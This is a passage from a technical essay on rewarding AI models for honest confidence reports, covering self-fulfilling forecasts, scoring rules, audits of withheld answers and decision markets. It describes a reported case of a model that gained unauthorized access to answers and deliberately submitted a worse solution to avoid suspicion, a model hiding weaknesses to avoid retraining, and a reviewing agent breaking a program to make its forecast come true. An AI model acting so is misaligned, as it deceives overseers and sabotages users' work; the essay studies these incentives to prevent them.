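so that each extra 0.1 of reported confidence raises the chance of success by 0.06. This could happen if a system gives more computation to tasks with better forecasts. A *fixed point* is a report that is still accurate after its own effect on the outcome is counted, which means that p(q) = q. The only fixed point here is 0.5.

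As before, the expected Brier penalty is the sum of the outcome's unpredictability, p(1 − p), and the squared error of the report.

| Report q | Success probability | Unpredictability | Squared error | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

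The only accurate report has the highest expected penalty. A report of 1 is wrong by 0.2, but it also makes the outcome easier to predict, which lowers the expected penalty by more than the error raises it. A report of 0 does equally well by making failure likely. The Brier score therefore does not favour a success rate of 80 per cent over one of 20 per cent.

Rewarding the answer separately doesn't help, because the reporter itself affects the outcome. Masking doesn't solve this either, because training can still reward the forecast for its effect on the answer.

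The joint reward of Damani and colleagues adds 1 for a success, which breaks the tie between reports of 0 and 1. It averages 0.60 for a report of 1, 0.25 for a report of 0.5 and 0 for a report of 0. The reward therefore favors a report of 1, which gives the user the higher success rate but is still 20 percentage points too high.

### How far does the best report stray from the truth?

In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that the example generalizes to every strictly proper scoring rule. For each rule, there are situations with a single fixed point in which some other report has a higher expected score. If the relationship between report and outcome is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the report with the highest expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it lies at the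 edge of the scale.

For a right-or-wrong answer, the size of the error depends on G, the convex curve behind the scoring rule. The expected reward for a report of q is now G(q) + G′(q)(p(q) − q). At a peak between 0 and 1 its slope is zero, which gives

q − p(q) = p′(q) × G′(q) / G″(q)

The left side is the report's error. On the right, p′(q) is how fast the success probability changes with the report, and G″(q) is how sharply the curve bends. For the Brier score, the right side is p′(q)(q − 0.5), so the reporter exaggerates away from 0.5 when higher reports make success more likely. If p(q) = 0.56 + 0.2q, the fixed point is 0.70, but the report with the highest expected score is about 0.77, which makes the true probability about 0.71.

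If the influence is never more than L, the best report under the Brier score is wrong by at most L/2. Simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues reached this limit for influences up to 0.5. Under the logarithmic score the limit is lower, at about 0.22L. In the worked example the influence is 0.6, large enough that the expected Brier reward has no peak between 0 and 1, so the best reports are 0 and 1.

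A designer who knows the maximum influence can make the error as small as desired by choosing a curve for which G′/G″ is small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve, and for G(q) = e^(Kq) the ratio is 1/K. With K = 60, the best report in the worked example is 0.525 and the true probability is 0.515.

The drawback is a very uneven scoring rule. With K = 60, a misreport of a given size is penalized about 22,000 times as much when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A network trained on such a reward might learn little about forecasts near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee is uneven in this way, and that the unevenness grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

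With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the report's influence on the outcome is small, the smallest error a designer can guarantee grows at least in proportion to that influence. The extra outcome lets the reporter shift its forecast between reports that would score the same if they were accurate, while the shift moves the true probabilities towards a distribution that scores higher. This limit applies to a reporter that forecasts a program's full range of possible test scores, but not to one that forecasts only pass or fail.

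Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes under a quadratic scoring rule equivalent to the Brier score, using 948 randomly generated relationships between forecast and outcome. They measured error as the straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities. The highest-scoring forecast had an average error of 0.10 and was on average 0.15 away from the fixed point.

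### Which training methods exploit the influence?

These results describe the report with the highest reward, but some training methods don't search for it. Suppose a designer records a batch of reports and outcomes, trains the reporter to predict those outcomes, and repeats this with the new reporter. Each round takes the recorded outcomes as given. In the worked example, when the reporter starts at 0.9, 74 per cent of tasks succeed, so training moves the report to 0.74. In the next two batches, 64 and then 59 per cent of tasks succeed, and the reports eventually settle at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues show that training of this kind leads to fixed points, provided the report's influence on the outcome isn't too strong.

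Reinforcement learning on the number itself works differently, because it also favours numbers that did well by changing the outcome. Starting from 0.6 in the worked example, slightly higher numbers have a lower average penalty, so the report drifts up to 1. Starting from 0.4, it drifts down to 0. Oesterheld and colleagues place policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO, among those that favour the best-scoring report over the accurate one.

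The risk is therefore greatest when the model writes its confidence before its answer and reinforcement learning scores that confidence against the verdict on the answer. CoCA is less exposed because its target is the group's success rate. In a group of eight, each attempt contributes only one eighth of that rate, which reduces the report's influence on its target in the worked example from 0.6 to 0.075. If the other seven attempts report 0.5, the best report for the eighth is also 0.5.

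An added head trained by ordinary prediction is safer still. In *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict, at every token, how good its finished answer would be and how much longer it would take. Their system uses these forecasts to decide which attempts to continue. It was up to 12 per cent more accurate than majority voting, with equal or lower average compute. The forecasts affect which attempts get finished, but the model learned to make them from completed attempts. Each forecast is about what would happen if the attempt were finished, so abandoning the attempt doesn't make the forecast false.

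Supervised training does not fully prevent a model from using its reports to influence the outcome and improve its score. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that a model may itself search for the report with the best expected score, or may start to use its influence only after training on historical data has ended. Selecting between models can also favor reports that influence the outcome. In the worked example, a developer who compares two reporters by their Brier scores in use would discard the one that always gives the accurate 0.5 and keep the one that always gives 1.

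### Payments that deter manipulation

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit to the scoring rule. In one of the paper's models, the success probability moves part of the way from its original value towards the report, q. The audit gives the forecaster an expected fine that grows with the distance between q and the original value. If the original value is 0.7 and the probability moves 20% of the way towards q, the best report under the Brier score is about 0.77 without an audit. An expected fine of (q − 0.7)² lowers the best report to 0.725, and a fine four times as large lowers it to 0.709.

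Chan proves that no finite fine makes the original probability the best report under a strictly proper scoring rule, unless that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1, because the rule otherwise leaves some reason to exaggerate. Chan's solution is to replace the scoring rule with a constant payment, so that only the fine gives the forecaster an incentive to report truthfully. Chan acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose such a fine on an AI system, and the audit must somehow detect how far the report is from the truth.

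It is also unclear whether the audit should check a report against the probability before the report or the probability after it. In another of Chan's models, confident forecasts push the probability back towards 0.5, as when supporters of a sure winner don't bother to vote. If the original probability is 0.9 and the forecaster reports 0.9, the probability falls to 0.64. The audit would approve this report because it matches the original probability, but the report would mislead anyone who relies on it. A report of about 0.78 would match the probability it produces.

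Repeating the task gives the designer a way to reward the fixed point directly. Suppose the policy makes two independent attempts after the same report q, with outcomes y₁ and y₂, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The designer charges the reporter

(y₁ − q)(y₂ − q)

The average charge is (p(q) − q)², which is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. In the worked example it is 0 for a report of 0.5 and 0.04 for a report of 0 or 1. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a general estimator, of which this is the two-attempt case. It removes the unpredictability term from the Brier penalty, so the reporter gains nothing by making outcomes easier to predict. The method suits a policy that can run twice with the same computing budget. It would be harder to use when the report's effect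 comes through a colleague, because someone who has already helped with a task can't come to it fresh a second time.

Competition between reporters can achieve the same thing. Hudson proposes rewarding each of two forecasters with its own score minus the other's. Neither gains an advantage by making the outcome easier to predict, because the other benefits too. When the policy in the worked example reads the average of two reports, each reporter does best by giving 0.5, whatever the other reports. Hudson's theory assumes that the forecasters have the same information. In toy experiments on forecasts that guide a choice between actions, this kind of training prevented manipulation and reduced manipulation that a model had already learned.

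### When no report is accurate, or more than one is

Sometimes there is no fixed point to reward, because no report matches the chance of success that results from it. Suppose a task has a 0.3 chance of success, and a colleague who sees a report below 0.5 helps and raises the chance to 0.9. Any report below 0.5 is then too low, and any report of 0.5 or higher is too high because the colleague doesn't help and the chance stays at 0.3.

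Boeken and colleagues recommend forecasting the outcome under each possible response. Here the reporter would give 0.9 with help and 0.3 without, and both forecasts stay accurate whatever the colleague decides. But only one of them can be checked against an outcome, which gives the reporter a new way to steer the decision.

In other cases, several reports would be accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while the newspaper's readers decide whether to withdraw their money. In their example, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 would all be accurate. If the newspaper repeatedly retrains the AI on the outcomes, forecasts that start slightly below 0.6 fall to 0.1, and forecasts that start slightly above it rise to 0.9. The AI ends up reporting honestly in both cases, but the forecast of 0.9 makes a bank run likely.

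A scoring rule can also favour an accurate report that leaves the user worse off. Suppose a policy solves a question 10 per cent of the time with a small computing budget and 70 per cent of the time with a large one, and the system grants the large budget when the report is at least 0.5. Reports of 0.1 and 0.7 are both accurate, because each matches the success rate that follows from it. The expected Brier penalty is 0.09 for a report of 0.1 and 0.21 for a report of 0.7. A reporter trained to minimize this penalty therefore gives 0.1, and the user gets a right answer 10 per cent of the time instead of 70 per cent.

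Some of the other methods don't fix this. The penalty based on two attempts is zero for both reports, so it favours neither. Repeated retraining keeps whichever budget the first reports led to. The joint reward favours the better outcome, averaging 0.49 for a report of 0.7 and 0.01 for a report of 0.1, but it also favoured a false claim of certainty in the worked example.

Checking the reports against the outcomes would not reveal the loss. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) describe the same problem in medicine. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to predict how long cancer patients will live and gives radiotherapy only to those with the longest predicted survival. Patients with fast-growing tumours would benefit most from radiotherapy, but the model predicts short survival for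 them, so they don't receive it. They die sooner as a result, and the model separates long from short survival even better than before.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show, in a simple setting with two groups of patients, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed any outcomes and so was no use for their decisions. A fall in calibration can therefore be a good sign, if it happens because people acted on low forecasts and prevented failures. To find out whether the reports help, a designer has to compare success rates under different responses to them, for example by randomly assigning computing budgets to a small share of tasks. In the two-budget example, this would show that the larger budget raises the success rate from 10 to 70 per cent, even if every report so far had been 0.1.

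## What if a low report means the answer is withheld?

Many systems show the user an answer only if the confidence report reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the system abstains with "I don't know," refers the question to a person, or calls another model. Withholding the original answer doesn't change whether it is right, but it can prevent anyone from finding out.

Withholding an answer causes no problem when training uses questions with an answer key, because the grader can check an answer that no user sees. It causes a problem when grading is expensive or requires someone to use the answer. For example, a company may have to install a software patch to learn whether it works, and it won't install one that the system has withheld. Training then scores only some of the reports, and the reporter can influence which ones.

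### How a reporter can avoid its score

Suppose the threshold is 0.6. The designer penalizes the reporter by the squared error (q − a)² on each released answer and applies no penalty on withheld ones. As before, the expected penalty on a released answer is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is above zero unless the answer is certain to be right. With p = 0.9, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.09, while a report of 0.5 has none because the answer is withheld. The reporter therefore does best by always reporting less than 0.6, and the system never answers.

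Replacing the penalty with a positive reward causes the opposite failure, in which the reporter releases every answer. If a released answer earns 1 − (q − a)² and a withheld one earns 0, an answer with a 0.1 chance of being right earns 0.66 on average when released with a report of 0.6. Adding 1 to every score would not change the best report, but here only released answers get the extra 1.

A fixed penalty for withholding sometimes solves this problem. At a threshold of 0.6, the right penalty is 0.24, the expected penalty for an honest report of 0.6. If p is 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of only 0.21, so releasing the answer is better than withholding it. If p is 0.5, the best report that still releases the answer is 0.6, and its expected penalty is 0.26, so withholding is better.

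The same repair fails at a threshold of 0.3, where the penalty for withholding would be 0.21. An answer with p = 0.4 clears the threshold, but an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.24, so the reporter withholds the answer. An answer with p = 0.1 should be withheld, but reporting it at 0.3 has an expected penalty of only 0.13, so the reporter releases it.

The difference comes from the scoring rule's convex curve, which gives the expected payment for an honest report. The payment for a withheld answer can't depend on the verdict, so the curve must be flat below the threshold, and a convex curve that starts flat can't fall afterwards. The Brier curve, q² − q, falls until q reaches 0.5. The joint reward of Damani and colleagues has the curve q², which never falls between 0 and 1, so paying t² for each withheld answer works at any threshold t.

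All reports on the flat part of the curve earn the same reward, so a reporter has no incentive to distinguish 0.05 from 0.55. This is a problem if the system uses the report to choose between asking a person and calling another model.

### One threshold and three payments

If the designer cares only about whether to release the answer, the model doesn't need to state a number. It can answer or abstain, and the designer pays 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. The average reward for answering is then

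p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when p is above t. At t = 0.6, a wrong answer costs 1.5.

| Success probability | Average reward for answering | Reward for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.75 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | Abstain |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0 | Answer |

Scoring a right answer 1, an abstention 0.6 and a wrong answer 0 creates the same incentive. Kalai and colleagues use this version in their experiments because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 0.6, a model should answer only when it is more than 60 per cent likely to be right.

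Kalai and colleagues' argument applies to tests as well as training, because developers use test scores to choose between models and methods. Tests that grade answers only as right or wrong reward guessing, as training graded that way does. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. They conclude that adding more tests for false statements won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

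Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question itself, which they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess when there is no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. Without a stated penalty, the model has to estimate how much an error matters to the user.

They tested the idea on SimpleQA's 4,326 factual questions with a simple method for reducing errors. The model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The table compares ordinary accuracy with the average score when the prompt stated the rubric for t = 0.5, which subtracts 1 point for each error.

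| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Score under the open rubric, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.14, 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, even though it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44 to 14 per cent of questions when the prompt stated no rubric. The same developer would adopt the check under the open rubric.

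The models abstained more as the threshold stated in the rubric rose, but not enough. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at 0.9 means that fewer than 90 per cent of the answers a model chose to give were right. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, and that three categories do not allow for an answer such as "I would guess".

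Training with these rewards could also make the model keep abstaining on hard questions that it might have learned to solve. Improving an answer's chance of success from 0.7 to 0.8 adds 0.25 to the average reward at t = 0.6, but improving it from 0.3 to 0.4 adds nothing if the model abstains either way. If all eight attempts in a GRPO group abstain, they all get a reward of 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

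### Averaging over thresholds

A reward based on one fixed threshold, such as 0.6, doesn't distinguish a report of 0.61 from one of 0.99. To elicit the model's exact confidence, the designer can draw the threshold t at random after the model has written its answer and its report q. If q is above t, the system releases the answer, and the model earns 1 if it is correct or −t/(1 − t) if it is wrong. Otherwise the system withholds the answer and the model earns 0.

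An honest report leads to the better choice at every threshold. Suppose p is 0.7 and the model reports 0.9. The exaggeration changes the decision only when the threshold falls between 0.7 and 0.9, and releasing the answer then loses reward on average. Understating p also loses reward on average, because the system withholds answers that would have earned a positive reward.

Instead of drawing one threshold, the designer can average the payments over all of them. Let w(t) be the weight on threshold t. The rewards for a report of q are then

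right answer: ∫₀^q w(t) dt

wrong answer: −∫₀^q w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* proves that honesty and best effort are optimal under these rewards for any continuous, nonnegative weights, provided the first integral is finite. If every threshold has positive weight, honesty is the only optimum. The paper also proves a converse, that a smooth reward for right and wrong answers must be such an average plus a constant for each verdict if it makes honesty and best effort optimal and never favours confidence in a wrong answer or doubt in a right one. The constant for right answers must be at least as large as the one for wrong answers.

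Two rewards from earlier experiments are averages of this kind. Weighting all thresholds equally gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which is the Brier-log hybrid that lowered accuracy by 20 points on DeepMath-103K. Weights of 2(1 − t) give 1 − (1 − q)² and −q², which is RLCR's joint reward. RLCR therefore rewards a model as if it faced many users with different thresholds, most of them fairly low.

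Averaging over thresholds requires a verdict on every answer, because the formulas assign rewards to low reports as well as high ones. Drawing an actual threshold requires verdicts only on released answers, since withheld answers earn 0. With equal weights, an answer with a report of 0.1 is still released 10 per cent of the time, so the reporter has a reason to get that number right. The disadvantage is that users sometimes receive answers that are probably wrong.

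### Forecasts that guide a choice

A system that can release an answer, ask a person or call another model needs a forecast for each option, but it sees only the result of the option it takes. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that this gives a forecaster a reason to lie. Hudson describes their example, in which one option succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. The decision maker takes the option with the better forecast and scores that forecast with a logarithmic rule.

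If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker takes the better option and the forecaster's expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If the forecaster claims the better option has only a 0.2 chance of success, the decision maker takes the worse one, for which an honest forecast has an expected score of −0.56. Lying raises the forecaster's expected score because failure at the worse option is easier to predict, and no one tests the false forecast.

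Othman and Sandholm proved that when a single forecaster advises someone who always takes the best-looking option, every scoring rule that treats the outcomes alike has this problem. A rule that rewards success more can avoid the problem but still gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate about the options not taken.

In Hudson's medical example, a type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without intensive care and a 20 per cent chance with it. The forecaster can falsely claim that intensive care would raise the risk above 90 per cent, so the hospital doesn't provide it. An honest forecast of 90 per cent without treatment has an expected Brier penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.16 for an honest forecast of 20 per cent with treatment, so the false claim improves the forecaster's expected score while making the patient more likely to die.

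The same problem affects *decision markets*, which Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Experts forecast the result of each option, the decision maker acts on the final forecasts, and the market cancels payments for the options not taken. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, by Chen, Kash and colleagues, gives the example of a manager hiring one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60 per cent chance of finishing on time and developer B 80 per cent. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70 per cent. The expert can earn money only by correcting A's figure, and only if the manager hires A, so the expert has a reason to claim that B is incompetent.

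Their solution is to give every option some chance of being chosen and to divide the score by that chance. If the manager hires A with probability 0.1, a forecast about A counts ten times as much when the manager does hire A. The probability and the division cancel, so the expert's average payment is the same as if the manager could observe both developers at work, and the expert no longer gains anything by steering the choice.

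Chen and colleagues also prove that a decision market can't guarantee strict honesty unless every option has some chance of being selected. If an option has no chance, two experts who disagree only about that option expect the same payment for any given report, so no scoring rule can make both of them strictly prefer the truth.

The later paper *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) compares the method to grading by a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question from each exam. Students will neglect any question they know the assistant won't grade. But if every question has some chance of being chosen, and the assistant divides the chosen question's mark by that chance, a student's expected total is the same as if the whole exam were graded.

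In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used scores of this kind to train simulated agents that each held part of the information needed for a decision. The agents learned to solve problems where only the chosen action's result is visible.

Random choice has serious drawbacks outside simulations because the decision maker will sometimes take a bad option, perhaps the worst one. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action if a random draw selects it. Giving bad options a very small probability would limit the harm, but training would then need a very large amount of data to include those choices.

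### Auditing withheld answers

The designer can grade a withheld answer without giving it to the user, which allows a safer kind of randomness. Suppose the designer audits a random fraction e of withheld answers and divides the penalty on each audited answer by e. If e is 0.05, the designer grades one withheld answer in 20 and multiplies its penalty by 20. Released answers receive the ordinary penalty. The reporter's average penalty is then the same as if the designer graded every answer, so honest reporting is strictly best above and below the threshold.

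Without the multiplication, the reporter would again hide almost everything. For an answer with p = 0.9, an honest report would carry an expected penalty of 0.09, but a report just under 0.6 would carry only 5 per cent of 0.18, or 0.009. The designer must also choose which answers to audit after the reports are made, in a way the reporter can't predict, and the policy must write an answer even when the system will withhold it.

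Audits save grading but make the reward much noisier. Let X be the ordinary penalty on a withheld answer, so that its audited version is X/e with probability e and 0 otherwise. The variance of the audited penalty is

E[X²]/e − (E[X])²

where E means the average. For an honest report of 0.3, X is 0.49 if the answer is right and 0.09 if it is wrong. Its average is 0.21 and its variance is 0.034. With 5 per cent audits, the average is still 0.21, but the variance is 1.51, about 45 times as large.

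Part of this noise comes from applying no penalty when there is no audit. The designer can remove it by giving every withheld answer a penalty of 0.21 in advance and using the audit only to correct that penalty. If an answer is audited, the designer adds (X − 0.21)/e, which may be negative, to its penalty. The average penalty for every report stays the same, so the incentive does too.

| Share of withheld answers audited | Variance compared with full grading | The same, with an advance charge of 0.21 |
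|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 10 | 5 |
| 5% | 45 | 20 |
| 1% | 230 | 100 |

With the advance charge, auditing 5 per cent of withheld answers requires 20 times as many withheld answers to estimate the average penalty as well as grading all of them would, but no more grading in total. Without the charge, it requires 45 times as many withheld answers and more than twice as much grading.

The noise matters because small misreports add so little to the average penalty. When the true probability is 0.3, a report of 0.4 adds only 0.01. For that difference to equal two standard errors, the designer would need about 1,700 withheld answers at each report if every one is graded, and about 104,000 if 5 per cent are audited and there is no advance charge. A large service could collect that many, but a small training run probably couldn't.

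Large multipliers also cause problems with training algorithms that limit extreme rewards. Suppose the algorithm caps every penalty at 1. With 5 per cent audits and no advance charge, a report of 0.5 would have a penalty of 5 after either verdict, which the cap reduces to 1. The average penalty is then only 0.05. A reporter with p = 0.7 would have an average penalty of 0.21 if it reported honestly, so it would do better to report 0.5 and have the answer withheld.

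If the designer can't remove the cap, a simpler scheme is to score a random 5 per cent of all answers, released or not, without multiplying anything. Every report then has the same chance of counting, so honest reporting is still best, although most of the verdicts on released answers go unused. Some withheld answers may also be easy to grade. For example, when the system passes a question to a person, it can compare the person's answer with the one it withheld.

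### Two competing reporters

Hudson scores each of two forecasters by its own score minus the other's, which lets the decision maker always take the best option. The decision maker needs a rule for when the forecasters disagree, and in Hudson's main version it believes the more optimistic forecast for each option.

In Othman and Sandholm's example, suppose both forecasters falsely give the better option a 0.2 chance of success and report honestly on the worse one. The decision maker takes the worse option, and each forecaster scores 0. If one of them instead gives the better option its true value of 0.5, the decision maker believes it and takes that option. The honest forecaster then expects to beat the other by 0.22, so the shared lie is unstable. Exaggerating the worse option doesn't work either, because the decision maker would take that option and the exaggerator would lose to an honest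 rival.

Hudson proves that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those of this competitive form can achieve this. The forecasters have no strict incentive to be accurate about options not taken, but they can't be too inaccurate, or a rival could gain by drawing attention to one of those options. If the decision maker chooses randomly among a few acceptable options, the forecasters report honestly on all of them, and the dangerous options can be given no chance of selection.

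Hudson's theory assumes that the forecasters have equal information, and without it competition can reward the same steering as in the hiring example. Suppose two forecasters know that option A succeeds 50 per cent of the time. One also knows that option B succeeds 45 per cent of the time, but the other believes the figure is 20 per cent. If the better-informed forecaster reports 51 per cent for B, the decision maker chooses B. The lie worsens that forecaster's expected Brier score by 0.004, but the rival's error worsens the rival's by 0.063, so the better-informed forecaster gains on its rival by lying.

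Small differences may be harmless in practice. Hudson trained a network to forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and randomly switched off parts of it to produce two slightly different forecasts. Competitive training still kept the forecasts accurate across all actions. Without it, the network became better at predicting the chosen action but worse overall, because it learned to steer the choice. As a result, the decision maker's performance stopped improving earlier. However, both forecasts came from one network, so the experiment is weak evidence about reporters with very different knowledge.

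Oesterheld proposes a simpler division of labour, in which one reporter recommends an option and the other forecasts its result. He has objected that this also works, even if the two know different things. Hudson worries that rewarding a recommender requires someone to put a value on the results, which is often difficult. Competition only requires the decision maker to say which forecast they prefer. Oesterheld doubts that this is easier, since comparing forecasts of many possible outcomes may be harder than judging one outcome that has already happened. He accepts that competition works for a wider range of preferences, including some that don't depend on average value.

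When answers are either right or wrong, the results are easy to value. A recommender can decide whether to release the answer, earning 1 if it releases a right answer, −t/(1 − t) if it releases a wrong one, and 0 if it withholds the answer. A separate reporter can then state its confidence after that decision, so a low report can't keep an answer from the grader. The designer would still need audits to get honest confidence reports for the answers that the recommender withholds.

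## What if the policy gains from a false report?

The case for separate rewards depends on the assumption that the policy gains nothing by giving one report rather than another. A *stake* is anything the reporter gains or loses from what it says, apart from its score under the scoring rule. Stakes can remain even when a designer keeps the two rewards separate, because other people and systems also respond to the report.

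### Where stakes come from

Users may prefer confident answers. Developers often train a preference model to predict which of two responses people will like better, and use its score as part of the reward. If the preference model scores the whole response, including the stated confidence, and people like 0.9 better than 0.6, the policy gets slightly more reward for writing 0.9. A judge model that sees the number while grading the answer can have the same effect if it gives higher grades when the number is high.

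Choosing which model to release can inflate reported confidence even without a reward for exaggeration. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model, and each version's confidence reports have a random bias with mean zero and standard deviation 0.05. If users rate the most confident version highest and the developer releases it, the released model will overstate its chances by about 0.08 on average.

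Reports can also affect what happens to the model later. If developers retrain a model on the subjects where it reports weakness, a model that aimed to preserve its current behaviour would have a reason to hide that weakness.

A policy can sometimes gain by understating its confidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a case that Anthropic documented with its model Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model with that concern might also lower its stated confidence.

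### How far a stake moves the report

Suppose the reporter gains b for each unit of confidence, so that a report of 1 brings b more than a report of 0. Let w be the weight on the Brier penalty. The expected reward is then

bq − w[p(1 − p) + (q − p)²]

Its slope is b − 2w(q − p), which is zero at

q = p + b/(2w)

With b = 0.1 and w = 1, the reporter does best by adding 0.05 to the true probability. With the same b and w = 0.1, it does best by adding 0.5. If the sum is above 1, the best report is 1.

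For other smooth proper scoring rules, the shift is b/(w × G″(q)), where G″(q) measures how sharply the rule's convex curve G bends at the report q. Under the logarithmic score, G″(q) is 1/(q(1 − q)), so the shift shrinks as the report approaches 0 or 1. The table gives the best reports for b = 0.1.

| Success probability | Brier, w = 1 | Brier, w = 0.1 | Logarithmic, w = 1 | Logarithmic, w = 0.1 |
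|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

A constant shift of 0.05 does little harm, because it leaves the ranking of almost all answers unchanged and a designer with a record of outcomes can subtract it. With a Brier weight of 0.1, however, every answer with at least a 50% chance of being correct gets a report of 1, and no correction can recover the differences between those answers. The logarithmic score preserves the differences at either weight, although its reports are still too high.

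Varying stakes are harder to correct for. Suppose the preference model rewards confidence in medical answers but not in mathematical ones. With w = 1 and b = 0.1 for medicine, a medical answer with a 0.62 chance of being right gets a report of 0.67. A mathematical answer with a 0.65 chance gets a report of 0.65, so it ranks below the medical answer even though it is more likely to be right.

The formula also supports using separate rewards. To keep the shift to 0.01 when b is 0.1, the designer needs a Brier weight of 5. That is too high for a joint reward, which at any weight above 1 can favour an answer that is certain to fail over one that might succeed. Separate rewards allow a weight of 5, provided that the policy doesn't maximize their sum.

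Training may be slow to find small distortions. The reporter's best report gets b²/(4w) more reward than an honest one. That is only 0.0025 in the first column of the table, far less than the random variation in reward between answers. At w = 0.1 the gain can reach 0.025, which is easier to learn from.

Many stakes depend on whether the report reaches a threshold, instead of rising steadily with it. For example, a website might show a "high confidence" badge on answers with a report of at least 0.9, and users might reward those answers. If the badge is worth B to the reporter, it gains by exaggerating up to 0.9 when w(0.9 − p)² is less than B. With w = 1 and B = 0.01, the reporter gives 0.9 to every answer with a success probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and reports the rest honestly. Unusually many reports at exactly 0.9 would suggest such a stake, although a model might also favour 0.9 because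 it is a round number.

### When the reporter profits from failure

A reporter that can affect the task can also gain by making the outcome easy to predict and then predicting it correctly. In *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) study this problem in prediction markets, which pay people for accurate forecasts. Their example is a market on terrorist attacks, where someone could bet that an attack will happen and then carry it out. They call a mechanism *principal-aligned* if it gives forecasters no incentive to take actions that are bad for the principal, the person who wants the forecast.

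An AI reporter can change the outcome it is predicting if it can edit files or continue the task after giving its report. Suppose a reviewing agent receives only the Brier penalty, and the program it reviews has a 0.6 chance of passing its tests. If the agent honestly reports 0.6, its expected penalty is 0.24. If it breaks the program and reports 0, it receives no penalty.

Shi and colleagues characterize the proper scoring rules that are principal-aligned. When the only outcomes are success and failure, the condition follows from the convex curve G(p), an honest reporter's expected reward when the probability of success is p. If G never falls as p rises, the reporter can't gain by lowering p. The slope of G at a report of q is the *margin for success*, which is how much higher the reward is after success than after failure. If that margin is never negative, the reporter also has no reason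 to cause a failure after it reports.

The Brier penalty doesn't meet this condition because its curve, q² − q, falls until q reaches 0.5. The designer can fix this by adding a reward of m for each success. Honest reporting is still best, and the curve becomes q² − (1 − m)q, which never falls between 0 and 1 if m is at least 1. If m is smaller, the reporter gains by making failure certain whenever p is below 1 − m. For example, if m is 0.5 and p is 0.3, honest reporting scores −0.06 on average and sabotage scores 0.

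At m = 1, the reporter's total reward equals the joint reward of Damani and colleagues. A joint reward can therefore be useful for a reporter that can interfere, even when a separate reward would suit one that can only observe.

The condition is more restrictive when there are three or more possible outcomes. If two forecasts have the same value to the principal, an honest reporter must expect the same payment for both. Otherwise it could gain by changing the task's outcome probabilities from the lower-paying forecast to one that pays more but is slightly worse for the principal. But a strictly proper rule must pay more for some equally valued forecasts than for others, so no strictly proper rule for full forecasts is principal-aligned.

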